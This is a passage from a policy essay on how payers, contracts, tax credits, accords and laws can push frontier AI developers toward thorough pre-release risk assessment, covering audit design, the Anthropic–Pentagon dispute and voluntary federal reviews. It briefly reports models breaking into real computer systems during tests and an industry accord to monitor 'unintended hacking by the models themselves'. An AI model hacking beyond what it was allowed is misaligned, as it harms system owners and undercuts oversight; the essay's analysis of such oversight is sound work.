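Level 2 would suit most payers best. Its auditors repeat a sample of the developer's tests, which gives them some indication of how much effort the developer put into testing. They interview staff and read decision records to check whether the developer followed its own rules for releasing models. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one on sale. At level 1, a payer gets something closer to a statement that a few weeks of testing found nothing alarming.

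But Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become practical only during 2026, and only with investment in common methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, though they were considerably uncertain about both.

Auditors' fees are small compared with the cost of delaying a major upgrade, so auditors should do most of their work during development and leave only the final checks for the weeks before release.

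Even preparing material for an outsider can expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

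### Choosing and paying the evaluator

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of one remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For about half of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had engineers repeat some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work.

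Auditors under the old arrangement often reported pollution just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new one were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that the terms auditors work under affect how honestly they report, although the experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most.

A government could copy the scheme by charging every frontier developer a fee and assigning it an evaluator at random from an accredited list, and foundations could add grants to the fund. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the developer only at level 3 and above. At level 2 they rely on other protections, such as a waiting period before staff can move between auditors and developers. The Gujarat results suggest requiring independent payment below level 3 too.

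The comparison is limited because anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution reading, whereas an AI evaluator needs rare skills and the developer's cooperation. A developer that dislikes its randomly assigned evaluator might offer only poor access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Random re-testing can be fairly cheap. If a developer reports 200 test results and falsified 20, an evaluator who repeats ten tests at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one with a false result. The GSA clause's right to test models could support some of these checks. But an evaluator can't find out what the developer should have tested and didn't by repeating reported tests, so they should also add a few that the developer has not seen.

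### Recovering money after a false statement

A payer that can't recognise a thin assessment when the report arrives may still be able to punish the developer later. Suppose a developer collects *V* by lying about its work, and has a chance *q* of having to hand over *m* times that sum. Honesty is the better choice when

*q × m × V ≥ D*

With a payment of $40 million and a shortfall of $36 million, the required chance of discovery depends heavily on *m*.

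| What the payer recovers | *m* | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
| The payment alone | 1 | 90% |
| The payment plus the 75% American penalty for tax fraud | 1.75 | 51% |
| Three times the payment, as the False Claims Act can allow | 3 | 30% |

The False Claims Act covers federal contracts and grants but excludes claims under the federal tax code. This gives contract conditions a considerable advantage over tax credits, although the IRS has its own whistleblower reward programme. A private foundation spending its own money can't use the Act either and would have to sue for fraud or breach of contract. California's SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but its fines are far smaller than the shortfall.

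The government also has to show that the false statement mattered to its decision to pay. An agency that knows a developer skipped its tests and keeps paying weakens its own case, so agencies can't rely on the law instead of reading the reports.

Whistleblower rewards would fill a gap left by level 2 audits, which assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditors. An engineer who knows that colleagues invented a test result doesn't need access to the model's internals to prove it.

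### Whether a modest credit is worth gaming

Arbel doubts that developers would take much advantage of the overlap between safety and capability work, because it would be "economically irrational" to design elaborate schemes to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, especially given the likely damage to a company's reputation. Arbel doesn't rely on this argument alone, and together with Eyal-Cohen has proposed attestation and audits.

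Relabelling can be simple. A developer with $100 million of work that serves safety and other purposes could gain $25 million a year from a 25% credit by calling all of it safety research, which would easily cover the accounting costs. Its researchers could carry on as before, so the main loss would be public money. Cutting the credit enough to make relabelling unprofitable would probably also leave it too small to change what a frontier developer does.

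Reputation is a better safeguard where outsiders can discover the truth. Arbel argues that prizes and public rankings are harder to game than tax credits, because a lab can't consistently fake the achievement needed to reach the top. In April 2025 Meta reached second place on LMArena, a popular ranking based on users' votes, with a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The public version later ranked about thirtieth. Meta drew wide criticism, as Arbel would predict, but only because people could download the public version and compare the two.

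## What happens when the payer's aims change?

A government that can pay developers to be more careful can also pay them to be less careful. This problem grows with the size of the payments, because a developer that earns a tenth of its revenue from federal contracts has more to lose by refusing than one that earns a hundredth, whether the government wants ten weeks of testing or the removal of a safeguard.

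In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models, and retaliated when the company refused. The Pentagon did not ask Anthropic to do less risk assessment, but the dispute is the best evidence so far of what a public buyer can do when it wants fewer restrictions.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

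American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave other customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

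In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new military AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar term, "any lawful use".

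The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, also worried about reliability and wondered whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he cited the company's ability to alter the model's guardrails and an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military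 uses.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labelling it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

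### Two rulings under two laws

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Congress had assigned review of one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (section 4713 of title 41) |
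| What counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Measures at issue | The label under section 3252, Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's order to contractors | The separate label under the 2018 Act |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Judges Katsas and Rao upheld the label, and Judge Henderson dissented |

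Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. In his memo justifying the label, Michael had written that the risk rose when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that the company did not fit the law's definition of a risk. But her order leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

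The D.C. Circuit majority held that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. Anthropic had no remote off switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas raised this at the hearing in May, saying that AI "three months from now will be totally different". On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

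Henderson read the law more narrowly. The word "manipulate" appears there beside words such as "sabotage", so she thought it covered only deliberate subversion and deceit, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Both rulings can legally stand because they apply different definitions. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The courts disagree more directly about why the Pentagon acted. In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply or run. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin also blocked Trump's wider ban and Hegseth's order against doing any business with the company.

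On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

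### How far a buyer's power reaches

Neither ruling prevents an agency from refusing to buy from a developer that rejects its terms. An agency can therefore insist on thorough assessments, as supporters of contract conditions want, but it can equally insist that a developer drop its restrictions.

The Pentagon went well beyond refusing to buy by using laws that governments had hardly ever used publicly. The Council on Foreign Relations found that no company had been publicly labelled under section 3252 before this dispute, and found only one public use of the 2018 Act, against a Swiss firm with Russian ties. The effects spread to private customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its Food and Drug Administration work.

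If the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, later governments could use the same threat for other purposes. A defence secretary who cared about testing might tell a developer to accept outside evaluators or lose its military business, and hint at applying the label if the developer refused. It is doubtful that the law would cover such a refusal, since the majority's reasoning depended on Anthropic's control over how the model works. Even so, a developer might comply to avoid months in court.

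The dispute shows less about risk assessment itself. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic neither ran nor supervised those tests. Still, assessment and use limits are connected. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", including how they fail. If a buyer insists on every lawful use, the developer can discover that a model is unreliable for a task but cannot rule out that task in the contract. It can only warn the buyer, train a better model or give up the sale.

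A government also rarely has a single aim. In April, while the Pentagon's label under the 2018 Act was in force, Anthropic was briefing federal officials on its new Mythos model and discussing cooperation with the White House. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. A developer that loses one agency's business over its safety practices may keep another's, unless the president forbids it.

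### Federal buying rules from 2024 to 2026

The US government's rules for buying AI had changed direction even before this dispute. Most of the changes came from the White House budget office, which can instruct agencies by memo.

In March 2024, under President Biden, the office gave agencies until December to check AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or else stop using it. They had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have it independently evaluated. In a second memo that September, on purchasing, the office told agencies to get the information they needed for these checks from suppliers, and encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask suppliers how they had tested it.

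Like the European model clauses, these memos created some demand for risk assessment, but mainly of the buyer's own use. They did not require developers to finish testing before public release. They would have given agencies some practice in asking for evidence, and a stricter rule could have built on that practice.

The purchasing memo's terms were due to apply to new solicitations from 23 March 2025, but the new Trump administration's budget office replaced the memo 11 days later, on 3 April. The new memos put more weight on speed, competition and American-made AI. They narrowed the earlier checks but still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before using them.

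The July 2025 executive order on "unbiased AI" then changed what agencies had to look for, requiring the language models they buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. In December the budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts and to ask suppliers for basic documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. A model card can include the results of dangerous-capability tests, so this might help an agency that wanted them. But the required questions concern accuracy and political bias, and a politically neutral model could still help a user design a pathogen.

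GSA's first draft of its AI clause, in March 2026, went further. It would have given the government the right to use a system for any lawful purpose and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Developers use such policies to decide which requests to block. If a developer had to switch off a filter for government users, a careful agency would need a separate assessment of that version, but the draft did not require one.

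After objections from suppliers and others, GSA asked for comments again in June and issued the final clause in October. The clause still leaves pre-release assessment to the developer. In just over two and a half years, without Congress passing any of these changes, the focus of federal rules shifted from how an AI system might harm people to mainly whether it was accurate and neutral and, at the Pentagon, available for any lawful use.

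### What the Constitution allows a payer to demand

Courts put some limits on how far a government can use its money to change a company's behaviour. The leading American case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad on the condition that they not use the money to promote prostitution and that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing it. Several groups challenged the second requirement because they feared it would alienate some of the people they were trying to help.

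The Court struck down that condition by six votes to two. It distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The government may decline to fund a message, but it may not require a recipient to profess the government's beliefs as its own.

This would leave most conditions on risk assessment intact. An agency that requires ten weeks of testing on the model it buys is specifying what it buys. Requiring the developer to test all its models would reach beyond the purchase, but testing is mostly conduct, and the 2013 case concerned speech. A duty to publish a risk report on models the government doesn't buy would be harder to defend, although governments often require companies to disclose facts. An agency almost certainly couldn't require a developer to declare support for stricter AI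 laws.

The same limits apply to a government that wants less caution. It can probably ask for a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but it would have a weaker case for requiring the developer to give every private customer the same version or to stop warning the public about AI.

A related Supreme Court ruling from 1996 protects government suppliers that criticise their customer. The court held that a Kansas county could not end a rubbish collector's contract in retaliation for his criticism unless its interests as a customer outweighed his right to speak. Lin held that this balancing test did not apply to Anthropic because the Pentagon had used its powers as a government and not just as a customer. She also held that Anthropic would have won under the test anyway. The protection is useful but slow, as Anthropic sued in March and waited until late August for Lin's final ruling, though she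 had temporarily blocked the measures after 17 days.

The First Amendment doesn't bind private foundations. A foundation could require a developer to publicly support AI regulation, subject to the rules on charitable spending, and could later require the opposite.

### Attempts to weaken state and European laws

Supporters of incentives can reply that laws change too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. If the Senate had agreed, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53, which its legislature passed that September. The Senate's version used a financial incentive, tying the ban to federal funds for broadband. In July senators removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to add a similar one to the annual defence bill also failed.

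President Trump then tried to achieve some of this by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law. Conditions on federal money for states must also legally be clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not coercive. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned.

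States also weaken or delay their own laws. New York cut the fines in its RAISE Act, and in August 2025 Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI by five months.

The European Union has changed course more slowly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. The proposal did not postpone the main duties on frontier developers, and the Commission's power to fine them took effect on schedule.

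A statute therefore doesn't guarantee permanence. But the main duties on frontier developers have so far survived in both California and Europe, while the 2024 federal purchasing memo was no longer in effect within seven months. A sceptic could answer that these laws are new and have faced only one American administration.

A government can also leave a law in place and stop enforcing it. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so a future attorney general with no interest in enforcing it could leave it with little effect, without any vote to repeal it. The law would still require developers to publish their frameworks and reports, and a later attorney general could start enforcing it again.

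### How quickly a payer or legislature can reverse itself

How long an incentive or a legal duty lasts depends mostly on how many separate bodies have to agree to change it, and less on which of the two it is. In 2023 President Biden placed a legal duty on developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as easily as he could have changed a purchasing policy.

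| Instrument | Who can undo it | How quickly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget office memo | The president's staff | A day | Trump's budget office replaced the 2024 purchasing memo six months after its publication |
| Federal contract | The agency, which usually has to pay the supplier's costs | Days to months | Several agencies dropped Claude within a week of Trump's order |
| Philanthropic grant | The foundation | By the next payment or renewal, depending on the agreement | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI lasted three years, and the board seat had no lasting protection |
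| Tax credit | Congress, sometimes by simple majority | Months | In July 2025 Congress ended the electric car credit from that September, instead of after 2032 |
| Statute | The legislature, or a higher one that overrides it | Usually months to years | The Senate rejected the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws |

Tax credits are harder to end than contracts but easier to end than ordinary laws. Congress must act to repeal one, but it can do so in a budget bill, and many credits expire unless Congress renews them. Congress let the research credit lapse for a year starting in 1995 and made it permanent only in 2015. The ten-year limit in the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would give developers some certainty, though Congress could still repeal the credit early.

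A contract condition that requires testing lasts only as long as someone at the agency wants to enforce it, even if the contract runs for ten years. The agency usually needs the developer's consent to add a demanding new duty in the middle of a contract, but it can relax one without that consent. It can stop asking for test reports, and the developer has no reason to complain.

A condition that may not last is also less effective while it does. Suppose a developer would have to spend $60 million on a specialist testing team and secure facilities, after which a policy would bring it $20 million a year net of running costs. If the policy has a chance *s* of surviving each year, and the first payment is certain, the developer can expect

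*20 ÷ (1 − s)*

in millions of dollars, ignoring interest. At a 90% chance of survival that is $200 million, and the investment is clearly worthwhile. At 50% it is only $40 million, so the developer doesn't build the team, even though it would gladly take the money in any year the policy lasted. It needs a chance of at least two in three. The same reasoning applies to a law that developers expect the next government to repeal.

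A foundation could place its whole grant with a third party, with instructions to release part of it each time independent evaluators confirm that the developer has finished an assessment. The foundation could then change its mind about future grants but not about this one. Several payers could also adopt the same standard. If three independent payers each have a 60% chance of keeping the standard for four years, there is about a 94% chance that at least one will. However, if only one remains, it might be too small to influence a frontier developer, and American agencies are hardly independent of one another, since they all answer to the same president.

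Congress could also write a purchasing condition into a statute. In 2018 it barred federal agencies from buying certain Chinese telecoms equipment, and from contracting with companies that use it, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. That rule has stayed in force through two changes of president. A similar law could stop agencies from buying models whose developers had not completed an independent assessment before release. A president could enforce the law halfheartedly or grant waivers where Congress allowed them, but could not replace it by memo.

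## Do incentives lead to legal duties or delay them?

A testing requirement usually lasts longer in a statute than in a memo or a grant, so it matters whether incentives make such a statute more likely. Arbel expects developers that accept incentives to build testing methods and practices that a later law can require. Critics of voluntary schemes fear that governments and companies will use the schemes as an excuse to avoid legislation.

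### From common practice to reasonable care

Arbel's argument relies partly on negligence law, under which a company must pay for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. When American courts decide what care is reasonable, they consider what other companies in the industry do. If a tax credit led most developers to test whether their models could help someone make a pathogen, the victims of an attack could cite that practice against a developer that skipped the test.

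A court can also expect a precaution that most of an industry has not adopted. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios, but they were cheap and easy to get. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the decision, later suggested a rule of thumb: a company is careless if it omits a precaution when

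*cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose a test would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 million. If the test costs $60 million, including the cost of delay, a developer can reasonably skip it. If a foundation then funds the development of a faster method that lowers the cost to $30 million, skipping the test becomes careless, even if no rival uses it yet. Courts rarely do this arithmetic explicitly, but the example strengthens Arbel's case, because an incentive could raise the legal standard just by making a good test cheaper.

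Arbel's favourite precedent is Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let competitors copy it. Nine years later, a federal rule required seat belts in new cars. Volvo had given regulators a proven device, but Congress passed the law authorising that rule only after Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) had turned car safety into a public scandal.

AI has a similar case. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google followed with their own frameworks, and 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish theirs. In 2025 California's SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. The companies' practice evidently shaped the law, but it may also have limited it, since the Legislature still let developers decide most of what the frameworks contain.

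### Why a voluntary scheme may postpone a law

Thilo Hagendorff argued in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) that companies' ethics guidelines suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, went further in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) and described the whole discussion of ethical AI as aligned with Silicon Valley's effort to avoid enforceable restrictions. Both were writing about promises that companies weren't paid to make. A tax credit or contract can at least come with conditions, but a legislator who opposes regulation could still cite it as evidence that legal duties are unnecessary.

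The best evidence that incentives delay legal duties comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. The experiments measured opinions rather than laws, so they support this explanation of how a delay could happen but don't show how long it would last.

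Some delay might be worth accepting. In the original example, the total benefit of testing to the developer and everyone else, after costs, is *20e − e²*, or $64 million at four weeks, $75 million at five and $100 million at ten. A voluntary scheme that gets a developer from four weeks to five therefore adds *g* = $11 million per release, while a law that requires ten weeks adds *G* = $36 million. With one release a year and a law that would otherwise arrive in *T* years, the scheme is worth having if it delays the law by less than

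*gT ÷ (G − g)*

years, ignoring the cost of the incentive. If *T* is three years, the limit is about 16 months. A scheme that achieved seven weeks would add $27 million per release and could delay the law by up to nine years before it did more harm than good. The danger lies mainly in weak schemes, which are also the easiest for companies to join.

### The 30-day review of frontier models

The United States began a voluntary scheme of this kind in 2026. President Trump planned to sign the executive order creating it on 21 May but cancelled the event because he did not want to risk America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reports. More than 60 conservative leaders, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign and to oversee frontier models more closely, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft asked developers for 90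 days of early access to their models. The version Trump signed on 2 June asked for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

This was Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order does not specify how long the public should wait after the partners get access.

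Developers receive no money for taking part, but they get confidentiality, protection for their intellectual property and a say in who gets early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that they may get closer cooperation on security, but also more probing questions about training data and test results. The order has no penalty for declining and states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence. Joining may still be little burden for developers, since the government can do its review while they finish their own tests.

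Less is publicly known about who has taken part. Fortune names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies expected to cooperate, and several had planned to send executives to the May ceremony. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed earlier to give a federal standards agency access to major models before and after release. These facts don't establish how many models the government has reviewed under the order, or whether any review changed a release.

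A White House official said the testing framework was ready by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*) but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). In September, 28 groups from across the political spectrum asked Trump to publish it. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*).

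Secrecy seriously weakens Arbel's argument, because courts can't treat a classified test as common practice and outside auditors can't learn from it. The tests also cover only hacking, so they would do little to prepare a law on biological weapons or loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider to catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models, and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners.

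Still, some lawyers and developers expect the scheme to become less voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns companies that the review could become mandatory in practice. *Trump's AI Order Tests Big Tech's Appetite for Oversight* (Clark, 2026) reports the same concern among some AI leaders. The head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's voluntary approach in a statement quoted by TechTarget.

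According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has also used compulsion, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer might therefore hesitate to decline the review, whatever the order's terms.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed another order and an accord with the industry. The order mostly changes vocabulary, telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name*. The accord deals with safety. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company promised to have:

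1. internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended hacking by the models themselves;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

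The outside check adds scrutiny at any company that did not already have one. But the auditor examines the company's controls, which need not include testing how dangerous a new model is. The companies did not promise to finish an assessment before release, do a minimum amount of work on it, publish the results or hold back a model that fails. A company could meet its commitment with one audit a year, however many models it released between audits.

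The signatories get no payment or legal protection in return. Trump backed the rapid expansion of data centres the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but not in exchange for the safety measures. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

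Some of the promised work was already under way. METR had examined Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for its September release, and OpenAI already had a safety committee. OpenAI's pilot with outside evaluators, which began in November, fits the third promise, but the company might have started it anyway.

Companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on commitments that the White House first obtained in 2023. OpenAI scored 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The scores are based on public evidence, so they may not reflect work that companies kept private.

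Members of the administration have described the accord much as the critics would predict. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished", while Amodei called it only "a start". The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But the signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Members of Congress were still pursuing three major bills in December, and two months is too short to tell whether the accord has slowed those bills.

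### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Older schemes have had more time to show results. After the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, regularly inspect and grade each plant. The industry's chief executives see one another's grades in private, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

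Arbel cites INPO as an example of an industry creating safety norms before regulators codified them. That is true of some norms, but the federal government had licensed commercial reactors since the 1950s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added many requirements after the accident. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed to this, but every utility joined it, so there are no non-member plants for comparison.

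In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees wrote that he thought the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) depended on the power of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped force out the utility's leaders. The utilities also had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers share some of that risk, but they compete for customers much more than the regional monopolies of the 1980s did.

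The history of staff training at nuclear plants supports both Arbel and the critics, because INPO's accreditation programme delayed a legal duty by years and then supplied much of its content. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue rules or guidance on training. The NRC decided in 1985 to rely on INPO's programme instead of writing binding rules. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had wanted binding requirements. The NRC issued them in 1993, based on the approach to training that INPO used, and plants could comply by keeping their INPO accreditation.

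A voluntary scheme can also lead to a law if it fails publicly. In 1998 European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. Official measurements showed they would miss the target, and the European Union adopted binding limits in 2009. If the American AI framework fails, outsiders may not find out, because they don't know what it was supposed to achieve.

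### Why safer volunteers don't prove that a programme works

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, has run Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982 for sites that go beyond its legal requirements. Member sites can fly a special flag and are exempt from routine inspections, but not from inspections after complaints or serious accidents. Arbel notes that their injury rates are about 50% below their industries' averages.

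But OSHA generally requires sites to have below-average injury rates before it admits them to the top tier. Suppose half the sites in an industry have two injuries a year per 100 workers and half have six, so the average is four. If only the safer half can join, members will have 50% fewer injuries than average even if the programme prevents none. Managers who apply probably also care more about safety than those who don't, and they may record fewer injuries for fear of losing the flag.

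A better test would compare members with similar sites that applied but had to wait. GAO found in 2009 that OSHA had not properly evaluated the programme and had kept some sites in it after deaths linked to serious safety failings.

The evidence for compulsory inspections is stronger. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some high-risk workplaces to inspect, which let David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compare 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), they found that inspections cut injuries by 9.4%. Recognition might work too, but nobody has tested it as rigorously.

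Any evaluation of the voluntary AI review will face the same difficulty, because the developers that volunteer may be the ones that already test most carefully. The government could randomly select some of the volunteers' models for a longer review and count the serious problems that appear after release in each group. But so few frontier models are released each year that a clear answer would take a long time.

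### Legal protection for developers that pass an audit

Legislators could also combine incentives with legal duties. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Similarly, a 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence in lawsuits over data breaches if their security follows a recognised standard.

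Protection from lawsuits costs the government little and can be valuable to developers. In the earlier example of a $10 billion accident, testing for ten weeks instead of four cuts the developer's expected damages from $150 million to $100 million, a reward of $50 million. The reward would rise to $150 million if passing a ten-week audit removed all liability, or to $100 million if it removed half.

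Full protection from liability would leave victims without compensation and give the developer little reason to fix a flaw it discovered after the audit. Partial protection would preserve some of that incentive. A weak audit would do more damage under liability protection than under a tax credit, because the developer would escape liability for dangers that nobody had looked for. The protection should therefore end if the developer misleads the auditor or changes the model substantially.

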